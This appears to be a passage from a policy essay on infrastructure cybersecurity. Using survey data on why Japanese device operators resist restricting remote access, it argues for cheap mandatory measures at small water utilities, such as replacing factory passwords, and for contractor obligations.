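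The Japanese calls provide some rare evidence about why owners refuse. Forty operators told Sasaki and colleagues that they could not or would not restrict who could connect to a device. Eighteen said they needed the current set-up for their operations, 12 saw no need because nothing bad had happened, four blamed their budget, four had nobody who could do the work, and two cited a manager's decision. These operators were not all public utilities, and small American water systems may be poorer. Still, a grant alone would not have persuaded most of this group. A rule might have persuaded the 12 who saw no need to act. The 18 who relied on their current set-up needed another way to do their work remotely.

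Operators resisted cheaper measures less. Only three said they could not set a strong password, while 26 said they could not restrict connections. Lawmakers could therefore require everyone to take the nearly free measures, such as replacing factory passwords and disconnecting equipment that nobody needs to reach remotely. They could require gateways and replacements only where public money covers the cost. Taxpayers elsewhere have a reason to contribute, since much of the harm from an attack falls on people who do not own the utility.

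A rule could also require the contractors who connect the equipment to change the factory password, put a gateway in front of the controller and add the modem to the utility's records before handing over the work. A contractor that serves thirty towns would have to learn how to do this only once, though it would pass the cost on in its prices. Modems already installed would stay as they are until someone found them.
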